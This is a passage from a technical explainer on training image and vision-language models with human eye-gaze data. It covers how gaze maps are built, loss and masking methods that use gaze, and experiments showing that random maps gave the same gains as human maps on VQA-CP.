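Every further choice changes this target. In the table, each fixation is assumed to fall at the centre of its patch. The table's values come from applying the Gaussian formula for a gaze map, taking the value at the centre of each patch and rescaling the four values to sum to one.

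| Treatment | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration weighting, no blur (G) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Every fixation counts equally | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Blur, σ = half a patch | 0.538 | 0.332 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| Blur, σ = one patch | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.054 |
| Blur, σ = two patches | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.240 | 0.153 |
| Top-2 mask of G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

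A narrow blur keeps the target close to G. When σ is two patches, the first two patches get almost equal weight, although the radiologist looked at one for twice as long as the other, and the patch that received no fixation gets 15% of the weight. A model trained on this target learns little more than the general area where the radiologist looked.

For REFLACX, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues recommend a blur with a σ of one degree of visual angle, to represent uncertainty in the measurement, and they weight each fixation by its duration. Their screen covered about 28 degrees from top to bottom, so if an X-ray fills the screen and a model uses 14 rows of patches, each patch is about two degrees high and σ is about half a patch. When the radiologist zooms in, one degree covers fewer image pixels, so a blur fixed in pixels would be too wide. REFLACX therefore lists the pixels per degree for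 every fixation. For DR(eye)VE, Palazzi and colleagues instead set the blur from the measured error of the glasses, which gives a σ of about 14 pixels.

Developers then shrink the gaze map to match the model's patches. If the four patches become two, adding the values in each pair turns G into (0.9, 0.1), which preserves each area's share of looking time. Taking the larger value in each pair gives (0.6, 0.1), which rescales to about (0.86, 0.14). This second method favours places with one strong peak over places where the gaze was more spread out. Developers must also apply any cropping, padding or rotation of the image to the gaze map, so that the two still line up.

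A binary mask goes further and marks each patch as relevant or irrelevant. A top-k mask marks the *k* patches with the highest values as relevant. In the example, the top-2 mask removes the difference between 600 and 300 milliseconds and treats the patch with a 100-millisecond fixation like the one nobody looked at. It also selects the same number of patches whether the abnormality is a small nodule or cloudiness across both lungs.

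A threshold lets the number of patches kept vary, but blurring the map can increase that number. In their 2023 experiments, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues scaled each map so that its highest value was 1 and kept everything above 0.15. Scaled this way, G becomes (1, 0.5, 0.17, 0), and the threshold keeps three patches. After the two-patch blur, the fourth patch has half the value of the first, so the threshold keeps all four and the mask marks the whole image as relevant.

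Some models don't need a map. Beckmann and Risse's model takes in a sequence of fixations, each with its position, start time and duration. This avoids the blur of a map and preserves the order of the fixations.

### Combining observers

When several people view the same image, the usual method is to average their maps. Xia and colleagues pooled gaze from at least four viewers for each BDD-A video. They argue that people look at several important things in a more or less arbitrary order, so different viewers cover different hazards at any moment, and that pooling dilutes stray glances at trees and buildings. It is worth scaling each person's map to sum to one before averaging, because otherwise someone who looks at an image for ten seconds has ten times the influence of someone who looks for one.

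Gaze cannot be averaged across drivers in DR(eye)VE, because no two drivers meet the same scene. Palazzi and colleagues instead combined one driver's gaze over 25 frames, about a second, and took the maximum at each point rather than the sum. Two brief but important glances at traffic lights then stand out as clearly as a long look at the road, but gaze is no longer weighted by duration. Without blurring, this method would turn G into three equal values.

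Gu and colleagues used several observers to clean labels for finding mitoses, the dividing cells that pathologists count when grading a brain tumour. Pathologists were hard to recruit, so the researchers trained 20 university students for about half an hour each and kept the 14 who passed a test. The students viewed 800 microscope images, half of which contained mitoses, and reported how many they saw.

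To make labels, the researchers pooled and blurred the gaze of a group of students. They removed values below a threshold that rose with the size of the group, deleted hotspots smaller than 400 pixels and placed a label at the centre of each remaining hotspot. The share of labels that marked a real mitosis rose from 32.1% with groups of three to 67.9% with all 14 students. The labels from all 14 covered 85.8% of the mitoses.

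About a third of the labels are still wrong. Pooling removes random fixations, but many students may look at the same brown speck that resembles a mitosis. The threshold also applies to total looking time, not the number of students, so one student could produce a label by looking at one spot for a long time. Counting how many students looked at each hotspot would test agreement more directly.

Networks trained on these gaze labels still did fairly well on a slide from another patient. They found 61% of its mitoses with 83% precision, compared with 72% and 85% for networks trained on pathologists' labels, and 47% and 79% for networks trained on labels from a simple detector of brown colour. The colour labels themselves were nearly as accurate overall as the gaze labels, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.739 and 0.758. Gu and colleagues suggest that the networks learned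 a spurious cue from the colour labels. If so, the kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number.

Gaze labelling took about 37 seconds of human time per image, because 14 students each spent about 2.6 seconds on it. In the earlier test, each student took 10.3 seconds per image to mark mitoses by hand. Gaze labels therefore save time only if a few viewers are enough or if people are looking at the images anyway. All 800 training images came from one patient, so it is uncertain how well the results would carry over to other tumours.

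### Splitting gaze by finding

When radiologists dictate a full report, their fixations often cover more than 80% of the lungs, even when the abnormality is much smaller, according to Pham and colleagues. To train a model to locate one finding, the developer has to pick out the fixations related to that finding, and the timing of the dictation can help. In REFLACX, radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it.

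Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tried many time windows and compared the resulting gaze maps with the drawn ellipses. The best window started 1.5 seconds before the sentence that mentioned the finding, or at the start of the previous sentence if that came later, and ended at the last mention of the finding in the sentence. Even then, the maps overlapped only modestly with the ellipses (IoU 0.233). Two findings in the same sentence also receive the same map.

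The split was still necessary, because training on gaze from the whole report lowered the network's IoU from 0.256 to 0.194, no better than the 0.201 it reached without any location data. The method also didn't transfer to the Karargyris recordings, where it did about as well as training without gaze. The timing may have suited the five REFLACX radiologists better than the one radiologist in the Karargyris set, or that set may have been too small or too different. The 1.5-second window therefore needs to be checked on new recordings rather than assumed to fit all radiologists.

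GazeSearch uses the dictation more loosely and anatomy more strictly. For each finding, Pham and colleagues kept every fixation up to the end of the last sentence that mentioned it. They then worked backwards from the last fixation inside the body part where that finding occurs, merging fixations within two degrees of each other and keeping at most seven. If necessary, they dropped the earliest fixations until at least half the remaining fixation time fell inside that area. Finally, they started each scanpath with a 0.3-second fixation at the centre of the image, to imitate COCO-Search18.

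GazeSearch tested whether its filter had kept the useful gaze by training classifiers on X-rays with and without gaze data. The AUC was 0.81 with either the full or the filtered gaze and 0.76 without gaze, even though the filtered maps covered only 44% of the lung area, compared with 91% for the full maps. This test probably overstates how well the filter works. The filter selects fixations using the findings in the radiologist's report, so the filtered gaze can reveal part of the diagnosis to the classifier. The filtered data also can't show that radiologists look at the expected anatomy, because the filter guarantees that result.

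The three labelling rules in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* can assign the same fixation to different findings. Suppose a radiologist looks at the heart at three seconds, at ten seconds begins a sentence reporting that it is enlarged, and at 18 seconds mentions fluid around the lungs. The most permissive rule assigns the early fixation to both findings, since both mentions come later. A stricter rule applies the GazeSearch filter, so the result depends on the anatomy and the number of later fixations. A hybrid rule combines that filtered gaze with the first few seconds of viewing. The 1.5-second window used by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues would assign the fixation to neither finding.

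### Predicting gaze for images nobody recorded

Gaze recordings cover a few thousand X-rays, while MIMIC-CXR contains hundreds of thousands. Developers can train a model on the recorded images to predict gaze, then use its predictions as targets for the remaining images. The model in *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin*, for instance, learns from the Karargyris and REFLACX recordings to predict sequences of up to 50 fixations on a chest X-ray.

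A model computes a predicted map from the image alone, so the map contains no new observation of that image. It can only reflect patterns the model learned from the recordings, and the easiest pattern to learn is the average. Xia and colleagues found that without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, their model predicted gaze near the centre of the frame. Palazzi and colleagues had a similar problem in 2016 and had to train on small random crops so that the gaze did not always fall in the middle.

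Xia and colleagues also showed their model unusual frames more often. They measured how far each frame's gaze map *P* differed from its video's average map *M* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*), which is zero when the two are identical. A frame with the distribution G gets little weight if its video's average is also G. If the average is instead (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0), the divergence is about 0.90, and the frame appears more often in training. Human raters preferred the human map in 59% of 462 trials and the predicted map in 41%, so the model's maps came fairly close to the real ones.

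Before using predicted gaze as a training target, a developer should check whether it matches recorded gaze better than the average map does. The test should use images the predictor has not seen, especially those where people looked somewhere unusual. If the prediction does no better on these images, the average map would provide the same training signal without a predictor.

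## Ways to put gaze into training

A developer can use a gaze target such as G = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) at several points in training. The choice affects how closely the gaze signal is tied to the model's answer and whether someone must record gaze each time the finished model runs.

| Method | Where gaze enters | Recorded gaze at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on map distance | Loss, through attention weights or a class activation map | No |
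| Penalty on sensitivity | Loss, through gradients | No |
| Masking | Image patches entering the first layer | No |
| Side task | An extra output | No |
| Gaze as input | An extra input | Yes, unless another network generates it |
| Pairing sentences with regions | Loss during pretraining | No |
| Reasoning traces | Text for fine-tuning | No |

### Matching the model's map to the gaze map

The most direct method adds a penalty to the training loss:

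L = L_task + λ · D(A, G)

Here L_task measures how wrong the answers are, A is the model map, D is some distance between the two maps, and the weight λ sets how much that distance matters.

For convolutional networks, D is often the squared error on a class activation map. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Follow My Eye*, use one in a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The network's last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps *f*ₖ, each a grid of 16 by 16 positions. The class activation map for class *c* is

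A_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x, y),

where the weights wₖ are the ones the final layer uses to score class *c*. Averaging A_c over all positions gives the score itself, so the map divides the score exactly among positions. However, each position already mixes information from a wide area of the X-ray.

The plain penalty is Σ (A − G)², summed over positions. Wang and colleagues expected gaze to be noisy, so they used

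(1 / 2σ²) · mean of (A − G)² + log σ,

where the network learns σ during training. A larger σ weakens the penalty when the maps keep disagreeing, and the log σ term stops σ from growing without limit. They write that setting σ to 0 gives back the plain squared error, but the formula is undefined there. Setting it to 1 gives half the average squared error. All recordings share one σ, so the network can't learn to trust a careful recording more than a careless one.

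Each class has its own map, so the penalty also requires choosing a class. Wang and colleagues use the class that the network predicts, so when the prediction is wrong, the penalty pushes the wrong class's map towards the right place.

For transformers, whose attention weights sum to one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Xia and colleagues used to find unusual frames, can also serve as the distance:

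KL(G‖A) = Σᵢ Gᵢ log(Gᵢ / Aᵢ)

Suppose the model's attention over the four patches is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), with most of it on the patch the radiologist never fixated. The divergence is 0.6 log 6 + 0.3 log 3 + 0.1 log 1, or about 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If attention moves to (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the divergence falls to about 0.17.

Whether training moves the attention depends on how much the move raises the task loss, and on λ. If the fourth patch contains a hospital's stamp that helps predict the label, moving attention away from it might raise the task loss from 0.30 to 0.50. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.44 if the attention stays and 0.52 if it moves, so training tends to leave it on the stamp. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.70 and 0.67, so training tends to move it away.

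*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) uses the divergence the other way round, KL(A‖G), to train vision-language models on egocentric video. This version is infinite if the model gives any attention to a patch where G is zero, as in the example. Blurring the gaze map prevents this only if the blur reaches every patch. Otherwise, the developer can add a small constant to the target.

The two directions also differ in which mismatch they penalize most. If the model puts all its attention on the first patch, KL(A‖G) is only 0.51, although the model ignores two patches that the radiologist viewed, while KL(G‖A) is infinite. Minimizing KL(G‖A) therefore requires the model to cover the places people looked, whereas minimizing KL(A‖G) mainly keeps it away from places they didn't. KL(G‖A) usually suits gaze better because a missing fixation is weak evidence that a place is irrelevant.

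A transformer has many attention heads, and the developer has to choose which ones to penalize. Pani and Yang avoid this choice by inserting a new attention block between the image encoder and the part that writes text. The block summarizes the whole clip as one list of numbers, called a query, and uses it to weight the patches in each frame. To build the target for these weights, they combine about 200 milliseconds of gaze, shift earlier gaze points to follow the motion in the video, and discard points on objects that have since disappeared from view.

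A map penalty is a sensible first choice when the gaze recording locates the evidence well and the network already produces a suitable map. It is also easy to apply when only some images have gaze data, because training can omit the penalty for the rest.

### Penalizing the wrong sensitivities

A network can attend to a place without using what is there, because later layers may discard it. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies its penalty to gradients rather than to attention. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly, and it depends on every layer between the two.

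The simplest penalty of this kind comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who worked with expert annotations rather than gaze. An expert marks the input values that should not matter, giving a mask *M* that is 1 for irrelevant values and 0 elsewhere. The loss then includes

λ · Σᵢ (Mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²,

where *x*ᵢ is an input value, such as a pixel, and *ŷ*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The penalty is zero if small changes to the marked values leave this sum of log probabilities unchanged.

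Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients in relevant areas but decided against it. When a network is confident, even relevant inputs may have small gradients, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Shrinking the gradients in irrelevant areas is simpler because the target is always zero.

The mask is safer if it marks only clearly irrelevant areas, such as a corner with a hospital's stamp, and leaves unviewed lung unmarked. If a developer instead used gaze to mark every place that nobody fixated, training would also penalize the model for using evidence that a radiologist saw in peripheral vision.

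Ranking losses avoid setting a target size for any gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues worked on questions about photographs, with a network that first detects objects and represents each as a list of numbers. Their human data came from people who sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question, but a gaze map can fill the same role. Each object gets a human importance of

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

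where E_in is the average value of the human map inside the object's box and E_out is the average outside it. If the four patches were the boxes, G would give them importances of 0.82, 0.56, 0.25 and 0.

The method measures how important an object is to the network by summing the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that object's numbers. These sums have no fixed scale, so the method compares only their order with people's ranking. For every pair of objects that the network ranks differently from people, the loss adds the difference between their gradient sums. Suppose the sums for the four patches are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network ranks patches 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4 differently from people, so the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

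Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, drop the requirement to match the full human order. They take a set *I* of objects that people probably used and minimize

min over i in I of Σ_{j not in I} max(Sⱼ − Sᵢ, 0),

where *S* is the correct answer's sensitivity to an object. The loss is zero as long as one object in the set matters at least as much as every object outside it. If the set contains the first two patches, patch 1 meets this condition and the loss in the example falls from 0.4 to 0. This looser rule suits gaze, because people often look longest at what is hardest to judge rather than at what matters most.

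Wu and Mooney add a second term for wrong answers. In their example, a network asked what a man is eating responds to the banana in the photograph but answers "hot dog", a more common answer in the training data. The term takes up to five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one and makes them less sensitive to the most influential object, relative to the correct answer. It gives less weight to wrong answers that are close in meaning to the right one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

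All these methods require differentiating gradients during training, which takes more time and memory than an attention penalty. They are still worth using when the aim is to reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut.

### Why published weights are not comparable

Ross and colleagues gave the human term a weight of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Pani and Yang chose 100 after also trying 0 and 1,000. Selvaraju and colleagues used 10, but they applied it to the task loss, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.1 on the human term. A weight multiplies a quantity whose size depends on the loss, so these figures don't show that human knowledge had 10,000 times as much influence for Ross and colleagues as for Selvaraju and colleagues.

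In the four-patch example, moving attention raises the task loss by 0.20 in each row of the table. Training favours the move only when the weight is above the break-even weight, which is 0.20 divided by the reduction in distance.

| Distance | Staying put | Moving | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(G‖A) | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Squared error, summed | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Squared error, averaged | 0.195 | 0.015 | 1.11 |

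A weight of 1 favours moving under the first two distances and staying under the third. Yet the last two rows differ only in whether the developer adds or averages the errors. On the 16 by 16 grid that Wang and colleagues use, adding them makes the penalty 256 times larger than averaging them. Pani and Yang add up the divergence over video frames, so their penalty also grows with clip length.

Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out validation data. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail here because validation images from the same hospitals contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it can still score well. They recommend raising the weight until the penalty and the task loss are about equal. In the example, that means a weight of about 0.21 (0.30 divided by 1.40), slightly above the break-even value. A stronger shortcut would need a larger weight.

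### Hiding what the expert did not view

Instead of discouraging the model from using part of an image, a developer can remove that part. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, do this with a vision transformer called EG-ViT. It divides a medical image into 14 by 14 patches. A binary gaze mask *m* then multiplies *z*ᵢ, the list of numbers for patch *i*:

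z̃ᵢ = mᵢ · zᵢ

The mask keeps 49 of the 196 patches. One version keeps the 49 with the highest gaze values, wherever they are, and the other keeps a 7-by-7 square of patches around the highest value. The first version can include several separate findings, while the square preserves the surroundings of one finding and drops the rest.

A diagnosis may depend on context that the mask removes, such as where a lesion lies in the breast. EG-ViT therefore includes a residual connection, a path that carries the original patches past the intermediate layers. Just before the last layer, the model restores the hidden patches in their original form and adds the original version of each visible patch to its processed version. In the four-patch example with a top-2 mask, the early layers process only patches 1 and 2, and the last layer receives all four.

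The connection also brings back any hospital stamp in the corner of the image. The last layer can still use the stamp, but the earlier layers cannot build features from it during training.

EG-ViT adds no new parameters, so developers can start from an ordinary pretrained vision transformer. Ma and colleagues also say that masking reduces computation. It does so only if the masked patches are removed from the sequence, because a patch multiplied by zero still takes up a place in it.

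According to *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, EG-ViT uses gaze only in training, which may leave it open to shortcuts in new images. If all the patches enter at test time, the early layers process four times as many as in training. Masking is most suitable when there are few images, the background is clearly distracting and the gaze reliably covers the abnormality. If the gaze recording is poor, masking is riskier than a penalty because the early layers never receive the masked evidence.

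### Predicting gaze as a side task

A network can also learn from gaze by predicting it. Its shared layers feed two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the gaze, and the loss becomes

L = L_task + λ · L_gaze.

According to Wang and colleagues, Karargyris and colleagues built a network of this kind that diagnosed chest X-rays and predicted the radiologist's gaze map. Learning to predict gaze is meant to give the network features that also help with the diagnosis. But the diagnostic output doesn't have to depend on those features, so a network can predict gaze well and still base its diagnosis on a shortcut.

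The side task can also be to predict summary statistics, rather than a map, alongside the diagnosis. In *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification*, Saab and colleagues reduce each recording to statistics such as how many different regions the radiologist looked at. They also tried using the statistics as rough labels in place of diagnoses. Such statistics can remain usable when a calibration error shifts every fixation by the same amount, which would spoil a detailed map. They are therefore a good option for recordings from cheap trackers, but they give the network little information about where to look.

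GazeX, the chest X-ray model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, uses gaze in one of the more detailed ways. For each finding, it learns to predict clusters of gaze, including each cluster's centre and the box around it. It also trains on videos of how the radiologist's attention changes, some matched to single findings and others to the whole report.

Predicted gaze can then guide the diagnosis. In *Gaze-directed Vision GNN*, one part of the network learns to generate a gaze map *g* from the image, with the squared error as its loss. A second part treats image regions as points in a graph and lets each exchange information with its nearest neighbours. It defines the distance from region *i* to region *j* as

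‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 3 · (gᵢ − gⱼ)² · gᵢ,

where *x* describes a region's appearance. With the values of G, the gaze term adds 0.16 to the distance from patch 1 to patch 2 and 0.65 to the distance from patch 1 to patch 4. Patch 1 is thus more likely to exchange information with the other heavily viewed patch. For patch 4, where *g* is zero, only appearance counts.

This design suits developers who want gaze to shape how the model processes each new image but cannot record gaze once the model is in use. Its weakness is that the generator may produce little more than the average gaze map.

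### Giving the model gaze as an input

If a person will view each image anyway, the model can receive that person's gaze. Beckmann and Risse turn each fixation into a token, a list of numbers of the same length as the ones that represent image patches:

token = P(start time) + L_D · duration + L_C · (x, y)

*P* is a fixed encoding of time, and the model learns the matrices L_D and L_C. The recording used to produce G becomes three tokens, one per fixation, and the fourth patch has no token.

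The image patches then draw on these tokens through cross-attention. Each patch produces a query *Q*, each fixation produces a key *K* and a value *V*, and the model computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where *d* is the length of the keys. The softmax turns the match between a patch and each fixation into weights that sum to one. The model adds the result to the patch, so the original image information remains. Every layer also adds the positions of the patches and fixations again, to help the model link a fixation to the right part of the image.

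In a two-way version, the fixation tokens also draw on the image, so the model can relate each fixation to what the person was looking at. This adds parameters to train. In both versions, every patch can use the whole recording, including later fixations, so the model can't run until the person has finished looking.

Gaze input is the natural choice for a tool that assists a radiologist during reading, but not for one that screens images before anyone has seen them. It also complicates comparisons with models that receive only the image, because a person's gaze can reveal what they concluded.

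### Pairing sentences with image regions

Vision-language models often begin with contrastive pretraining, in which they learn to match images with their reports. For image *k* in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(sₖₖ / τ) / Σₗ exp(sₖₗ / τ)],

where *s*ₖₗ is the similarity between image *k* and report *l*, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when an image matches its own report better than the others. It does not specify which sentence belongs to which part of the image, but a radiologist who looks and dictates at the same time supplies that information.

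*Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of the radiologist's dictation to make a gaze map for each sentence. Its system, EGMA, computes the similarity between every sentence and every image patch, and learns to make it high for the patches the radiologist looked at during that sentence. It then takes the highest similarity for each sentence and for each patch, averages these, and uses the averages in the usual contrastive loss. Training omits the gaze term for images without gaze data.

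EGMA uses binary labels and marks every patch with non-zero gaze as a match. G becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), which discards the differences in looking time.

*Seeing Like Radiologists* criticizes this loss of detail. Its model, CoGaze, keeps the gaze as a distribution and converts a sentence's similarities to the patches into another distribution, *S*. It compares the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

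JS(G, S) = ½ KL(G‖M) + ½ KL(S‖M), where M = (G + S) / 2

*M* is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the divergence stays finite even when nobody looked at a patch. If *S* were (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), the divergence would be about 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. CoGaze also discards the weakest gaze values before comparing the distributions, which removes some noise but may delete brief, useful fixations.

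Both methods depend on timing. Radiologists tend to look ahead of what they are dictating, so gaze recorded only during a sentence can belong partly to the next finding. Beckmann and Risse describe a variant without dictation, which treats two images as a matching pair if people's gaze followed similar paths on them.

Pairing is the method to consider when a hospital has many images with reports but gaze data for only a few of them. The pretrained model can then be used for several tasks, such as retrieving similar cases or writing reports.

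### Guiding written reasoning

Vision-language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, use gaze to produce examples of such reasoning for training. They recorded people in 7,109 trials as they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched photographs. A large annotation model then received the image, the question and the list of fixations, and wrote a trace in the form

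(s₁, p₁), (s₂, p₂), …, answer,

where each *s* is a written step and each *p* is the point in the image that it refers to. The annotation model did not receive the correct answer, so it could not simply write a justification for it. Sarch and colleagues sampled 25 traces per trial and discarded those flagged as wrong, repetitive or self-contradictory.

They compared several rules for using the fixations. The strictest requires a step for every fixation. A second lets the annotation model choose a subset, and the loosest lets it both skip fixations and add points of its own. For the recording behind G, the strictest rule produces three steps. Under the second, the model might keep only the two longer fixations, and under the loosest it could also cite the fourth patch.

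The reason for loosening the rule is that people look back at things to refresh their memory or check a count, and a model may not need to. But looser rules give the annotation model more influence over the result. Even under the strictest rule, the fixations show only where the person looked, and the annotation model's explanation of why is a guess. Sarch and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the generated text with people's spoken thoughts, recorded during the task.

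A smaller model learns to reproduce the traces from the image and question alone. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries new questions and receives a reward:

R = 0.95 · answer accuracy + 0.05 · correct format

The format score requires at least one valid image coordinate, but the reward doesn't depend on whether people looked there. Any tendency in the final model to choose the places people look at therefore has to persist through a training stage that doesn't directly reward it.

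Reasoning traces suit questions that take several steps, where a single gaze map would blend the steps together. They also avoid having to choose an attention layer, since the model writes out the locations in its text. For a judgement made in a single glance, or a classifier that produces no text, one of the penalties is simpler.

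## Question answering and visual search: gains from gaze and from random maps

A model that answers questions about photographs can often guess the answer without using the photograph. If most of the bananas in its training data are yellow, it can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. Researchers built the VQA-CP test (visual question answering under changing priors) to expose such guessing. The most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that has only memorized common answers scores badly. For questions that begin "What sport", for example, the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

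Selvaraju and colleagues used VQA-CP in 2019 to test HINT, their method of training a network to rank the objects in an image by importance as people do. They had human attention maps for about 6% of the data, but accuracy rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same between training and test, it rose from 62.85% to 63.38%. With a quarter of the maps, accuracy on VQA-CP still rose by about five points.

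Applying the same ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.37%. To find out why, Selvaraju and colleagues hid the objects one at a time and measured how much the network's score for its answer changed. The gradients had a rank correlation of 0.48 with these changes, and the attention weights only 0.10. A network can therefore learn to attend where people do and still base its answer on the wording of the question.

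The results by question type gave a reason to doubt that HINT avoided this problem, though it seemed to. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes-or-no questions but fell from 11.96% to 10.61% on number questions, which often require finding and counting the right objects.

### Random maps gave the same gain

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human maps caused the gain. They repeated HINT and SCR, Wu and Mooney's looser method, which only requires one important object to outrank the unimportant ones. They then ran both with maps that should have been useless.

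One set of maps inverted people's importance scores, so training favoured the objects that people had ignored. For example, scores of 0.82, 0.56, 0.25 and 0 for four objects became 0.18, 0.44, 0.75 and 1. Another set contained random numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows average percentage accuracy over five runs.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
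|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no maps | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random maps | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human maps | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted maps | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random maps | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty on every answer, no maps | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human maps and 8.0 with random ones. Drawing new random numbers on every pass through the data, so that the network never had a stable target, made no difference (48.1%). The networks trained on human and random maps were both right or both wrong on about 91% of the test questions.

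Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the VQA-CPv2 training data, but a less common one in the test data. A network that becomes less likely to answer "no" will therefore do better on the test even if it makes no better use of the image.

Three results support this account. Training accuracy fell by about 10 points with HINT and human maps, which would be odd if the network had learned to find better evidence. Nearly all of the test gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps and to 66.9% with random ones. Accuracy fell on VQAv2, where the habit of giving common answers is useful. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small rise on VQAv2, but they had also continued training on questions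 without human maps, and Shrestha and colleagues saw small improvements too when they did the same.

A further test dropped the maps and added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Fine-tuning with this penalty on 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, more than HINT achieved with human maps.

It is less clear how the penalty changes the answers. Suppose an answer is correct for a share *q* of the questions with a certain wording, and the network receives only the question. With a penalty of weight λ, the score that minimizes the loss is *q* / (1 + λ) instead of *q*. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so "no" still ranks above "yes". The tendency to answer "no" probably weakens because fine-tuning is short and stops before the network reaches this minimum, but the experiments don't show how.

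Training on human maps did shift the network slightly toward the objects people found relevant, as intended, but the gain in accuracy didn't depend on this shift. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often a correct answer was "improperly grounded", meaning that the object that most influenced it was not among the three most relevant to people. With human maps, this was true of 70.24% of correct answers for HINT and 80.22% for SCR. Both figures were lower than with inverted or random maps. HINT's sensitivities also had a rank correlation of 0.102 with the human maps after training on them, compared with 0.051 after training on random maps and 0.011 at baseline.

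The HINT maps came from people sharpening blurred images, and the important objects in SCR came from people's written explanations. None of these maps came from an eye tracker. Recorded gaze is usually noisier evidence of what mattered, so a gain from gaze needs the same controls.

### Replies to the negative result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept the criticism of HINT and SCR but argue that a better training objective can extract something useful from human maps. Their method adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

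- The network should answer correctly when it receives only the important objects.
- It should spread its probability evenly over all answers when it receives only the unimportant objects.
- Its sensitivity to unimportant objects should be zero.
- Its ranking of objects should resemble the human one.

The first two terms remove objects and check the answer, so they train reliance directly. HINT has no equivalent terms. The method improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on changed data from CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Ying and colleagues repeated the random-map control and report that the improvement disappeared, as expected if the real maps carry useful information.

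They also found that predictions were more accurate when the network's map both matched the human one and reflected what the network used. A match alone did not help. Their tests of whether a network is right for the right reasons predicted accuracy on changed data no better than ordinary accuracy did.

Poor inputs may also have hidden the value of human maps. The networks in these experiments depend on a separate object detector, which makes mistakes. If the detector describes a cat as a dog, training the network to rely on that object will not help it answer "cat". Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that such methods can be much more effective when the input contains the relevant information.

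The test itself may also be at fault. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, start from the principle that a correct answer should require both sound reasoning and use of the relevant part of the image. Even on a test that meets this principle, better use of the image may not raise accuracy, because the reasoning can still fail. If a test also allows correct guesses, accuracy can rise without better use of the image.

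They checked four tests with changed answer frequencies, including VQA-CPv2, by altering the objects a model receives and seeing how its answers changed. Between 64% and 78% of the correct answers did not depend on the relevant objects. A model could therefore do fairly well on all four tests without the ability they were supposed to measure.

Reich and Schultz then built a test that is much harder to pass by guessing. They took questions whose answer is an object in the image, such as a cat, and changed the correct answer by replacing that object with up to ten others from the same category, such as a dog or a bird, while keeping the question the same. UpDn, the network that Selvaraju and Shrestha had used, scored 40.09% with the original images and 16.27% with the altered ones. Only 3.70% of its answers for the altered images were correct without relying on the relevant objects.

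Correcting the detector's mistakes about relevant objects during training raised UpDn's score on the changed questions to 64.36%. Its score on the original questions rose only from 40.09% to 41.67%, so an ordinary test would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The replacements were in verbal descriptions of the objects (name, attributes and position), which are much cleaner than pixels, so the changed questions might be harder for a model that works from pixels.

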